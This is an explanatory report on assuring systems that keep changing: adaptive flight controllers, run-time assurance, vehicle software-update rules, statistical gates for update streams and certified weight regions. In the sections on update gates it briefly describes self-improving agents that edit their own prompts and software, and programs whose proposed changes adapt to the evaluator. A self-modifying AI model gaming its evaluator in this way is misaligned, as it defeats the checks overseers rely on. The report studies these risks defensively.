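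Engineers usually handle this by storing different gains for different speeds, altitudes and weights. Rushby says a controller often has as many as 30 of these gain schedules. Each needs certification, and the controller must move smoothly between them. An adaptive controller instead adjusts its gains according to how the aircraft responds.

The adjustment creates a second control loop around the first. If it took five steps to correct the gain in this example, the error would have grown to 7.6 times its original size. The adjustment mechanism would also be learning from motion that the bad gain had caused. An adjustment that reacted too quickly might respond to a gust of wind as if the aircraft had changed, and choose a gain that started an oscillation. Each component can look reasonable on its own, but Rushby notes that they share the control task and can interfere with each other.

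The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space, passed through a wide range of conditions in a single flight. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began a small, rapid oscillation, and lowered it when the oscillation became too strong. This kept the gain near the highest value the aircraft could tolerate.

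On November 15, 1967, an electrical disturbance affected the controls while Michael Adams was climbing to 266,000 feet. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams apparently misread an instrument and turned the aircraft further the wrong way, and it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin, but during the dive that followed, the MH-96 controller began a strong oscillation in pitch. The control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and the controller did not lower its gain as the aircraft descended into thicker air, so $b$ was rising while $K$ stayed too high. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

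Rushby oversimplifies the accident by attributing it to adaptive control, since the electrical fault and the heading error came first. But the adaptive controller did fail during the dive, when Adams might still have saved the aircraft. The MH-96 used the oscillation to determine when to reduce the gain, and it could not lower it once the oscillation had pushed the control surfaces to their limit.

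Modern control theory could help with some of the difficulty. Rushby describes a two-part argument in which the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation stays small, and the adaptation stays small if the conventional part keeps the aircraft stable. To avoid circular reasoning, engineers would have to show that both conditions hold at the start and that neither can fail first. Even then, the controller would not be the deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm that DO-178 expects.

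### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance removes the need to prove that an adaptive controller behaves well. The best-known version, computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, combines an unverified controller that normally operates the system, a verified backup, and a decision module that chooses between them. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to choose, in which the decision module predicts what would happen if the unverified controller acted for one more control interval and the backup then took over.

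Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe. If the system is in state $x$, the adaptive controller proposes command $u_A$, and the backup would issue $u_B$, the rule is

$$u=\begin{cases}u_A & \text{if } f(x,u_A,d)\in R \text{ for every disturbance } d\in D\\ u_B & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ predicts the state after one interval, and $D$ contains the disturbances, such as gusts, that the engineers have allowed for. If the system starts in $R$ and the backup never takes it out of $R$, the system stays recoverable whatever the adaptive controller proposes.

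Suppose an unmanned aircraft is taxiing toward a stop line at 10 meters per second. The backup brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs $10^2/(2\times2)=25$ meters to stop. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the adaptive controller can accelerate by at most 1 m/s². In the worst case, the aircraft would travel 1.0 meter before the next check and reach 10.1 m/s, then need another 25.5 meters to stop. The adaptive controller may therefore keep control if the line is at least about 26.5 meters away. If the line is 26 meters away, the backup takes over and stops the aircraft with a meter to spare.

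This calculation does not use the adaptive controller's weights, so they could change every second without affecting the evidence for the safety claim, just as software agents can keep learning under a fixed limit on their authority. An engineer who changed the backup or the decision module, however, would need new evidence. Certifying the arrangement would in effect authorize all future changes to the adaptive controller. The certificate would establish only that the aircraft stops before the line, not that it taxis efficiently or follows the right route.

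Rushby finds this attractive as a way to reduce the number of gain schedules and improve trim, the fine adjustment that keeps an aircraft flying efficiently. An adaptive controller would provide the performance, so the certified controllers would need to be safe but not especially good. There could then be fewer of them, and they should cost less to certify.

Rushby is much more skeptical about damaged aircraft, which supporters of adaptive control often give as the main reason for using it. Engineers calculate the recoverable set for an intact aircraft, and they cannot usefully list in advance every way a wing might break. A damaged aircraft might need to exceed the normal limits to survive, so there would have to be a switch to remove them. Rushby considers an automatic switch impossible to certify and believes pilots would never use a manual one. Run-time assurance therefore works better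 for modest improvements in ordinary flight than in emergencies, where adaptation might matter most.

### How large the recoverable set should be

A small estimate of $R$ makes the backup intervene more often than necessary, while one that is too large permits accidents. Engineers can calculate one estimate in advance for all conditions, which takes little computing power in use but has to allow for the worst case. An estimate recalculated during operation fits the current conditions better but may take too long to compute on a small onboard computer.

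*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two by measuring the backup's properties in advance and using them to build a safe region for the current conditions. In three runs of one configuration, the backup intervened once per run on average and never for more than 1.05 seconds. The calculation took 0.0281 milliseconds on average. The longest took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times the average, and the paper leaves this difference for further investigation. Even the longest calculation fits easily within the 50-millisecond control period, but a certifier would need a justified upper limit, which a preliminary latency test cannot provide.

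*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a method that leaves a robot's main controller alone as long as a certified switch to a recovery mode remains possible. Many other methods correct the controller's commands whenever the system nears the edge of its safe set. With the paper's method, engineers need an accurate model only of the recovery mode, which is useful when the main controller keeps changing. The guarantee after the switch holds only for disturbances up to a stated size.

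Another option is to prove that the adaptive controller itself can recover. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) tests this in a simulation that starts outside the safe set. The safety function $h$ is negative outside the set and starts at $-1.35$.

| Controller | First entered the safe set | Guaranteed time limit | $h$ after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
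| Knows the true parameters | 0.636 s | 2.324 s | 1.202 |
| Adaptive, with a safety margin | 0.528 s | 2.324 s | 1.178 |
| Naive, with no margin | 0.707 s | None | −5.320 |

The naive controller entered the safe set and then left it, so a test that stopped at the first entry would have counted it as a success. The adaptive controller stayed safe without knowing the true parameters. The guaranteed limit on its recovery time was more than four times the actual time, which shows how conservative such bounds can be. These results come from a single starting point in a simulation, so they illustrate the theorem but don't show how the method would perform on an aircraft.

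### What run-time assurance depends on

Run-time assurance requires engineers to define the safe set in terms that software can check, such as speed, bank angle or distance from a stop line. It offers little protection against violations of requirements that engineers cannot easily express this way, such as "do not confuse the air traffic controller".

The sensors must also be accurate. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is 25 meters from the line but its sensor reads 27. The decision module lets the adaptive controller accelerate for another interval, and the backup then takes over too late, stopping the aircraft 1.5 meters past the line. Engineers could add a margin for sensor error, but the backup would then intervene earlier. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for systems that predict their environment, recommends that protective layers rely on partly independent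 evidence. If the adaptive controller and the decision module shared a faulty camera, one error could cause both to fail.

The backup has to work in the conditions where it is needed. On a wet surface that reduced braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the aircraft would need 33.3 meters to stop. If the backup took over at 26 meters, the aircraft would overshoot the line by more than 7 meters. Some situations may have no simple backup. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one in the air has to keep flying until it can land.

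*Towards Safe World Models* also notes that an alarm alone is not run-time assurance, which needs both a backup and a condition for switching to it. By that standard, the alarm in AEGIS, the software that approves updates to a sepsis model, is not run-time assurance. The survey recommends reporting false alarms and task success along with successful recoveries, since a system can avoid accidents by stopping constantly.

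Finally, the protective software has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the unverified controller. If an operating system crash stops the backup or the decision module, the system loses that protection.

### Software updates for road vehicles

Cars receive software updates much more often than aircraft do, and regulators have concentrated on controlling the release of updates. The main international rule is UN Regulation No. 156, which entered into force in 2021. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024.

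The regulation first requires an authority to assess the manufacturer's system for managing updates. If the system passes, the manufacturer receives a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that model. If it does, the manufacturer must obtain an extension or a new approval from the approval authority before releasing the update. If it doesn't, the manufacturer records its assessment and may go ahead.

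Vehicle owners must receive information about an update's purpose and the changes it makes. If the update fails to install, the vehicle must return to the previous software version or enter a safe state. Software identification numbers let authorities check which approved software a vehicle has.

An update that makes lane-keeping assistance steer harder could affect the approved steering system, while new map icons would not. A retrained pedestrian detector is harder to classify. If the car still passed every braking test in its type approval, the manufacturer might conclude that the update needed no extension of that approval. But if those tests included no one in a wheelchair, they could miss that the new detector was worse at recognizing wheelchair users. The manufacturer makes the first judgment about whether its own update needs approval, although an authority has examined its process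 for deciding. California's SB 53 also relies on the developer to judge whether a change is substantial, but a substantial change requires a new published report, not approval.

China involves the government in more updates. Under 2021 rules from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), a manufacturer must file an over-the-air update with the ministry before releasing it. If the update changes technical parameters related to safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the manufacturer must apply to the ministry in advance. It may not add or update an automated driving function over the air without approval. In February 2025, MIIT and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a joint notice tightening supervision of driver assistance and over-the-air updates. A manufacturer that uses an update to fix a safety defect must also treat the update as a recall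 and file a recall plan with the market regulator. Since January 2026, a national standard, GB 44496-2024, has set technical requirements for software updates in newly approved models.

The distinction between driver assistance and automated driving therefore matters a great deal in China. With driver assistance, the driver remains responsible for watching the road, and a filing may be enough for an update that leaves the registered parameters unchanged. But a filing only gives the government advance notice of a change and does not establish that the change is safe. A driver who has learned when the old version brakes too late may also misjudge the new one, the problem Ferrario and Hatherley describe in hospitals.

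Both the UN and Chinese rules are written for manufacturers that release identifiable software versions. A company can still learn from its whole fleet by collecting driving data, training a model centrally and sending the new weights to every car. Cars that adjusted their own weights on the road would be much harder to fit into these rules, because after a week 100,000 cars could have 100,000 different models under the same software identification number.

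## Statistical tests for approving a stream of updates

Medical change plans and vehicle approvals both depend on testing a new version before release. A test at the 5% level approves a worthless update, meaning one no better than the version in use, at most 5% of the time. That may be acceptable for one update a year. But if a company tests 20 independent worthless updates, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

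$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

A second problem is that small losses can add up across updates, as with OmniPilot's error allowance, even if every test gives the right answer. Many gates permit a small loss because ruling out a tiny loss takes far more data than ruling out a moderate one. If ten updates each lose one permitted point, the system loses ten points in total.

### Bio-creep

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when a trial shows that a new drug is not much worse than the current one, and the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They called an update acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

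In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each step was acceptable by that definition, but after two steps both measures had fallen by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the third, the maker kept retraining the same kind of model on more data, so the proposals tended to improve.

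The table shows sensitivity under five approval policies. Specificity followed a similar pattern.

| Policy | Slow decline: final | Ups and downs: final | More data: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Model becomes useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
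| Test against every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Testing against the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Testing against the original prevented most of it but did badly in the second simulation, where the original was so weak that a new version could lose much of the progress made since and still pass. The last policy avoided both failures because it required each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

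In the third simulation, approving every update gave much better average sensitivity than the stricter policies did. All the policies that allowed updates ended with sensitivity above 95%, so the stricter ones mainly delayed the improvement. Patients seen during the delay would have had a less sensitive test.

### Spending an error budget

An error budget limits the total risk of false approvals over many tests. The simplest method divides the budget equally among the tests. With a 5% budget and 20 tests, each update has to pass at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false approval at or below 5%. Passing at a stricter level requires more data or a larger improvement, and the company has to know in advance how many updates it will test.

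If the stream has no planned end, the company can give each test a smaller share than the one before. For a total budget $\delta$, one such rule gives test number $t$ the level

$$\alpha_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

These shares never total more than $\delta$, however long the stream runs. With a 5% budget, the first test gets about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%, so later updates need much stronger evidence. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also uses shrinking shares for an agent's edits to its own software. The paper acknowledges that it does not prove the complete design safe.

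Feng and colleagues avoid using up the budget by returning each share to it after a while. Their policy limits the expected number of bad approvals over the most recent 15 periods to 0.2. It can continue indefinitely, but the guarantee covers only that window, so the limit would allow about two bad approvals over 150 periods. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

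Another option is to limit the share of approvals that are bad. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this for agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows. Their gate, TRUST, divides a budget $q$ over $T$ rounds. Without the adjustment that a language model makes for promising candidates, and below a preset cap, the level for each round works out as

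$$\alpha_t=\frac{q}{T}\,(R+1),$$

where $R$ is the number of updates already approved. With $q=0.30$ and 30 rounds, the first level is 1%. After four approvals it is 5%, because one mistake among five approvals is a smaller share than one among one.

TRUST evaluates the evidence as a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1 and bets, one test example at a time, that the update is acceptable. If the update is unacceptable, the bets make no profit on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. At the 5% level, TRUST approves the update as soon as the bettor has $20. At the 1% level, the threshold is $100. TRUST can stop early without making false approvals more likely.

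Gao and colleagues compared several gates on three sets of tasks and two language models. A greedy gate approved any candidate with a higher validation score, and 45.59% of its approvals were not improvements on separate test data, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. They also tried two gates from *SGM* (2025), which limit the chance of making any bad change during a run. One approved no updates, and the other approved three across all its runs.

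TRUST's advantage in final performance was much smaller. Its agents gained 24.8 points on average, and the greedy gate's gained 23.6. The greedy gate approved about half of the genuine improvements, compared with about one in seven for TRUST, and this made up for most of its mistakes. But the greedy gate's agents fell by an average of 5 points from their best earlier version to a later one, while TRUST's fell by less than 0.1. These drops would matter to an operator whose users depend on every version, but perhaps not to one who uses only the final version.

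TRUST's formal guarantee is also weaker than its results. With the settings used, the guarantee is that on average no more than 30% of approved updates will lose 10 points or more. The observed rate of 2.78% comes from five runs per setting and is weak evidence of how often TRUST would fail in a longer stream.

### Reusing test data

Even with an error budget, testing many updates on the same examples remains a problem. The developer learns something about the test set from each result and can fit the next update to it, even without intending to cheat. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, a developer would run about 34 candidates a week through a fixed test suite.

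*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulates a developer who exploits this. The original model is already the best possible, so every change makes it worse. The developer adjusts the weight on one irrelevant variable at a time and tests each result on the same 100 cases. If a change passes, the developer moves that weight further in the same direction.

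A gate that tested each of 50 proposed updates on the same 100 cases, at the 10% significance level, approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, its tests indicated that AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The approved updates suited those 100 cases by chance.

The remedy starts by telling the developer only whether each update passed. Each test then gives the developer only two possible results to react to, so every path the process could take can be counted. Over 15 tests, there are $2^{15}-1=32{,}767$ possible candidate updates. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among them would mean testing each at a significance level of about 0.0003%, and few good updates would pass.

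Feng and colleagues recover some of this lost power by giving each passing update's share of the budget to later tests. They also account for similarity between versions. Two models trained on nearly the same data tend to pass or fail together, so testing both carries less risk of a pass by luck than testing two unrelated models. In the most powerful version of the method, the developer states in advance exactly how it expects to retrain the model, and the gate makes a smaller correction for updates that stay close to that plan.

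In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 opportunities to update, most of the proposed updates were real improvements. On average, equal division approved 2 updates, recycling 4.5, and the method with a stated plan 5.5. The final AUC was 0.75 with equal division and 0.80 with the stated plan. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive care records, with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

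These methods let developers test more updates on the same small test set, but they can't tell from a rejection whether the model was slightly too weak or had failed badly on one group of patients. If they inspect the failures to find out, the guarantee no longer holds for later tests on the same data.

TRUST instead handles reuse by requiring stronger results on examples that may have appeared in earlier rounds. In one setting, removing this correction raised the share of approved updates that were not improvements from 10% to 23%. The operator has to choose the size of the correction, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value from data.

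### When the data drift

The error guarantees described so far assume that the difference in performance between two versions stays fairly stable over time. Feng and colleagues tested their error-budget policy in a case where this assumption fails, with proposed models that were worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. The policy approved some of them at those times, and final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for a model that was never updated. More data from those periods would only have strengthened the evidence for the wrong approvals.

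Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a gate that learns which approval policy suits the current conditions. It runs several policies side by side, such as approving everything, testing each update statistically, and declining to make any predictions. After each period, it changes the weight $w_j$ of policy $j$ according to that policy's loss $\ell_j$:

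$$w_j\leftarrow\frac{w_j\,e^{-\lambda \ell_j}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\lambda \ell_k}}.$$

Suppose two policies start with equal weight and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3. With $\lambda=1.6$, their new weights are 58% and 42%. If the second policy keeps doing worse than the first, its weight soon falls almost to zero.

An absolute guarantee is possible because the gate can decline. Choosing the best of several policies helps little if all of them are bad. If declining carries a fixed loss, such as the time a doctor needs to assess the patient unaided, the gate can decline when every model is failing. Feng proves a limit on the average loss, provided that conditions change by no more than a stated amount from one period to the next. In the simulations, the limit was 1.6 times the loss from declining.

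The version that could draw on 12 policies matched or beat the best of four fixed policies in all four simulations. On hospital records from 2009 to 2019, it kept the average loss in predicting deaths at about 0.08. Approving every quarterly update did slightly better, at 0.075, because the updates happened to be good and the data changed slowly. On Yelp reviews, where the error of a frozen model rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over ten years, repeated statistical tests did best and the learning gate did almost as well.

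The guarantee covers the average over time, so individual versions can still be bad. It also requires correct answers for a fresh sample in every period. The system blends the predictions of several models with changing weights, so users may not receive any single version that somebody has approved. People fix the list of policies, the penalty for declining and the reweighting rule beforehand, which could count as authorizing the procedure in advance, but not the model.

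### The paired gate

A model that learns a series of tasks needs a test for each one, since an update may improve the newest task while damaging an old one. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, study this for a robot's policy, the model that chooses its actions. They write the conditions for approval as a contract. Let $g_0$ be the candidate's success rate on the new task minus that of the current version, and let $g_j$ be the corresponding difference on earlier task $j$, measured against a stored reference version. In their experiments the contract requires

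$$g_0\ge 0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_j\ge -0.05 \text{ for every earlier task } j.$$

The candidate must therefore gain at least 5 points on the new task and lose no more than 5 on any old one. The true differences are unknown, so the gate calculates a lower limit $L_j$ and an upper limit $U_j$ for each. If $q_j$ is the required value, the gate

- accepts the candidate if $L_j\ge q_j$ for every task
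- rejects it if $U_j<q_j$ for any task
- defers it otherwise.

If the required value on an old task is −5 points, a candidate with an interval from −3 to +1 passes, and one with an interval from −12 to −6 is rejected. A candidate with an interval from −8 to +2 is deferred because its interval contains −5. Retesting a deferred candidate requires fresh data and another share of the error budget.

The choice of reference version matters here too. If success on a task went from 30% to 90% and then to 26%, the last version would still be within 5 points of the first. Ma and Wu therefore replace a reference with a newly accepted version when the lower confidence limit indicates that the new one is at least as good. If the intervals are correct, the reference never gets worse on its task, which prevents bio-creep. Later updates may still undo improvements that were too small to prove.

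The amount of data this takes depends heavily on how the gate calculates its limits. Both methods below run the old and new versions from the same starting conditions and record a difference of +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. A common method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, puts the limits at a distance

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m/\alpha)}{n}}$$

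on either side of the average difference, where $m$ is the number of tasks compared and $n$ the number of pairs for each. Suppose there are three comparisons and a 5% error budget over the whole stream, of which the first update gets $\alpha\approx0.0304$. Even if the two versions behave identically on an old task, the gate cannot pass the candidate until $r$ is at most 0.05. That takes 4,229 pairs per comparison, or 25,374 episodes for three comparisons with two versions each.

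The paired binomial gate counts the wins and losses separately and calculates exact limits for each. If it has seen no disagreements, it needs only enough pairs to satisfy

$$(1-0.05)^n\le\frac{\alpha}{4m}\approx0.0025,$$

which gives $n=117$. If the new version failed where the old one succeeded in 5% of cases, 117 pairs in a row without such a failure would occur only about 0.25% of the time.

Hoeffding's formula needs 36 times as much data because it uses only the number of pairs and the fact that each difference lies between −1 and +1. Its interval is equally wide whether the two versions always agree or constantly disagree. The paired gate needs less data when the versions agree often, which is common when an update leaves old skills unchanged.

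### What the gate missed

Ma and Wu tested these gates in a simulator in which a robot pushes objects a given distance with a single action. The ten tasks differ in how easily the objects move. The robot starts with two tasks and can update as each of the other eight arrives. They ran the sequence 32 times, with a limit of 2,000 test episodes per stage.

They also measured missed opportunities. A round is an opportunity if at least one candidate satisfies the contract, and it is missed if the system adopts no such candidate. If four candidates are good and the system adopts one, it has missed no opportunity, but counting the unused candidates would give a 75% failure rate.

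| Method | Updates adopted | Adopted updates that broke the contract | Opportunities missed | Final success | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0% | None adopted | 100% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Direct fine-tuning, no gate | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 |
| Replay, no gate | 100% | 5.9% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | None adopted | 100% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 0% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 |

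The Hoeffding gate was no better than freezing the model. The paired gate had no observed contract violations, but it missed most of the opportunities and ended far behind replay. Replay broke the contract in 15 of 256 updates because those updates improved the new task too little, but none of them damaged an old task beyond the allowance.

The paired gate falls short almost entirely because of its budget of 2,000 episodes. Each accepted task adds another comparison, which leaves fewer pairs for each one. Each comparison also needs more pairs, because the gate divides its error allowance among more comparisons and gives later updates a smaller share.

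| Update | Pairs available per comparison | Pairs needed if old behavior is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| First | 333 | 117 |
| Second | 250 | 150 |
| Third | 200 | 170 |
| Fourth | 166 | 185 |

After three acceptances, the gate could not approve even an update that left every old skill unchanged. Deferring did not help, because the error share shrank with each attempt. Three updates out of eight is 37.5%, almost exactly the adoption rate in the experiment. With ten tasks at the eighth attempt, the checks on old skills would need 4,440 episodes, so a budget somewhat more than twice as large might have let the gate keep approving updates.

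A separate comparison supports this. When all the gates judged the same stream of candidates with 20,000 episodes per stage, the paired gate accepted 229 of 256 and missed only 4 of 233 opportunities. The Hoeffding gate still accepted none.

In the main experiment, replay made the gate unnecessary, but direct fine-tuning left the robot performing worse than if it had never learned anything. A gate's value therefore depends on how reliable the learner is, which a company may not know until it has tested some updates. The paired gate would have looked better than replay on violation rate alone, so evaluations should also report missed opportunities.

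The simulator was a constructed one-step task, and its design favored the paired gate. One of the four candidates in each round changed only the setting for the new task, so it could not affect the old ones. Large models share most of their weights between tasks, so their versions would probably disagree more often. If the two versions disagreed on 20 of the 333 pairs for an old task at the first update, with each doing better on ten, the lower limit would be about −5.6 points. The gate would then defer even though the versions had performed equally well.

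Some opportunities for improvement would be lost whatever the budget. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers programs that can propose any change to themselves, including changes that adapt to the evaluator. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can both accept every improvement and reject every other change. Limits on running time and the number of proposals make such a gate possible, but only for the bounded score it measures.

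### What a passed test certifies

Passing a test supports claims only about the tasks in that test. The robot's contract covers neither an eleventh task nor physical damage, so passing it supports no claim about either. Adding tasks to the contract protects more skills, but as the pushing experiment showed, it also leaves less test data for each task.

The claim also applies only to cases like those sampled. Developers sometimes use simulations to get more test cases, but a larger sample from a faulty simulator has the same fault. In another experiment, Ma and Wu searched for good actions using a learned simulation that left out part of the physics. The simulation overestimated the success of the chosen actions by 40.8 points when the search reused the same simulated cases, and by 41.9 points when it drew new cases each time. Only tests in the real environment could have exposed the error.

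Finally, the test measures performance at the time the sample was taken. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, cite a model that predicted which emergency patients would need hospital admission. It relied on inputs such as breathing rate and how patients arrived, and its performance dropped when COVID-19 changed both. A mathematical proof that an update leaves old behavior unchanged could replace some repeated tests, but it would not have helped here, because performance dropped without any change to the model.

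For that reason they recommend monitoring approved models with control charts, which factories have long used to detect faults in production. One type, the cumulative sum chart, adds up small excesses until the total crosses a limit. Suppose a hospital expects a 10% error rate but counts only the excess above 12%, to allow for ordinary variation. If the rate rises to 15%, the chart adds 3 points a week, and a limit of 12 points triggers an alarm after four weeks. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but raise more false alarms. Late diagnoses would delay the alarm, though charts of the model's inputs can give an earlier warning.

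## Formal guarantees that survive an update

A statistical test covers one candidate update, so a system that changes often needs many tests. Engineers could avoid some of them by proving that every model in a region of possible weights has a required property. Any update that stayed inside the region would then keep the property.

Such a region would be a mathematical version of a change envelope. A regulator or manager could approve it once, and the system could then learn within it every second. The region has to be small enough for engineers to prove the property, but large enough for the model to learn something new.

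### Certifying a region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, begin with a specification. A function $\phi(\theta,x,y)$ scores a model with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, and lower scores are better. In their experiments, the average score is the error rate on an earlier task. A locally invariant domain is a connected region $T$ that contains the current weights and satisfies

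$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta \quad\text{for every }\theta'\in T.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, every model in the region has an error rate of at most 10% on the earlier task. The definition does not require the model to learn anything new. A region containing only the current weights would qualify, so the researchers look for the largest region they can find.

Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so the paper restricts the search to simple shapes such as boxes and zonotopes. A box gives each weight its own minimum and maximum. A zonotope can also have slanted sides, so it can fit some safe regions more closely. The paper works out the method for boxes.

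To check a box, software passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight is between 1 and 2 and its input is between 3 and 4, their product is between 3 and 8. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each output. A test case counts as correct only if the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. An optimization procedure enlarges the box, with a penalty for exceeding the error limit, and a final check certifies the result.

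The calculation covers only the sampled cases, so a claim about similar cases needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 20/2000}\approx0.039$. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% therefore requires a worst-case error of at most 6.1% on the sample. If engineers fix the box before drawing these cases, one sample covers every model inside it, so later updates that stay inside the box can use the same certificate without the problem of reusing test data.

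### Projecting an update

When training proposes weights outside the box, software moves each one to the nearest allowed value. For a weight with minimum $l_i$ and maximum $u_i$, this projection is

$$\Pi(\theta)_i=\min\big(\max(\theta_i,l_i),u_i\big).$$

Suppose a hospital model raises an alarm when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2\ge1$, and it must do so for a patient with $x_1=x_2=1$. The current weights are $(2,1)$, which give this patient a score of 3. The box of allowed weights runs from 1 to 3 for $w_1$ and from 0 to 2 for $w_2$. The lowest score this patient can get within the box is $1+0=1$, so every model in it raises the alarm for this patient.

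Retraining now produces the weights $(-0.5,0.6)$, which give a score of 0.1, so the model would miss the patient. Projection changes them to $(1,0.6)$, which raises the score to 1.6. But if retraining produced $(0.4,1.5)$, which scores 1.9 and is already safe, projection would still change it to $(1,1.5)$. The box excludes some safe models because its sides cannot follow the line $w_1+w_2=1$. A zonotope could include more of these models.

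The largest box may not be the most useful. This box has an area of 4, the largest possible for a certified box centered on the current weights. Another box, with $w_1$ from 1.5 to 2.5 and $w_2$ from −0.5 to 2.5, has an area of 3 and the same lowest score. If the new task required $w_2=-0.4$, only the smaller box would allow it.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. Their boxes kept growing during optimization, apparently in weights that hardly affected the output, but the best boxes for learning the next task appeared early. The researchers therefore save several boxes and choose among them when new data arrive.

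Each additional task has its own region of allowed values, and later updates must stay where all the regions overlap. If one task allows $w_1$ from 1 to 3 and another allows 2.5 to 4, only the range from 2.5 to 3 remains. Without old data to recalculate the regions, the overlap can only stay the same or shrink as tasks are added.

### How much the models could still learn

In one set of experiments, a small network with two convolutional layers and one output layer learned handwritten digits in five successive pairs. When the network was given the pair each image belonged to, all the continual-learning methods preserved its performance on earlier pairs as it learned new ones. When it had to choose among all the digits seen so far, accuracy fell as pairs were added. The certified method was competitive with the others and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

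That guarantee could greatly limit learning. In a two-task version of the harder test, a network confined to an ordinary certified box reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits, whereas always guessing one of the two would have scored about 50%. When the researchers used examples from the second task to decide which weights should be free to move within the box, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such examples, the best result was 39%. The method therefore works much better when engineers know roughly what the model will have to learn next, as the writers of a medical change plan do.

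A larger image network, ResNet18, was trained in full on the first task, but only its final classifier was updated afterward, so the certificate did not have to cover changes to the rest of the network.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, an agent learns to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, and then learns a new layout. The researchers list every square of the first layout where a move could lead into a hole. They then calculate a range for each of the agent's weights. As long as every weight stays within its range, the agent's preferred move from each of those squares is safe.

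After unrestricted training on the second layout, the agents still chose a safe move in 88% of the risky squares of the first layout. But only 10% of their runs there were safe, because one bad move on the route is enough to cause a fall. With elastic weight consolidation, the figures were 94% and 60%. Agents kept inside the certified box scored 100% on both measures, and agents trained with any of the three methods learned the new layout perfectly. On an eight-by-eight grid, the certified agents did somewhat worse on the new layout.

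The proof requires a finite list of situations and an agent that always takes its preferred action. It does not establish whether the box contains any policy that can do the new task.

### Carrying certificates into retraining

*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) was an earlier step toward this kind of guarantee. Its method attaches a certificate to each verified property and is meant to keep that certificate valid during retraining. For example, a property might require that a collision-avoidance network never advise "no conflict" for a stated range of inputs.

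Each certificate gives a range for every neuron. A checker confirms that the ranges in each layer imply those in the next, and that the final ranges imply the certified property. During retraining, the method adds a few examples from the inputs each certificate covers and penalizes neuron values that fall outside their ranges.

If a certificate still breaks, software first tries to verify the property again. If that fails, it adjusts the neurons' biases, the constants they add to their weighted inputs. Suppose a neuron must stay between 2 and 5, and its weighted inputs now range from 1 to 3. Its bias must then be between 1 and 2, and the software sets it to 1.5. If no bias works, the software can try to widen the neuron's range without invalidating the property, but it may have to drop the certificate. Every certificate that remains is valid, but the method does not guarantee that all of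 them will remain.

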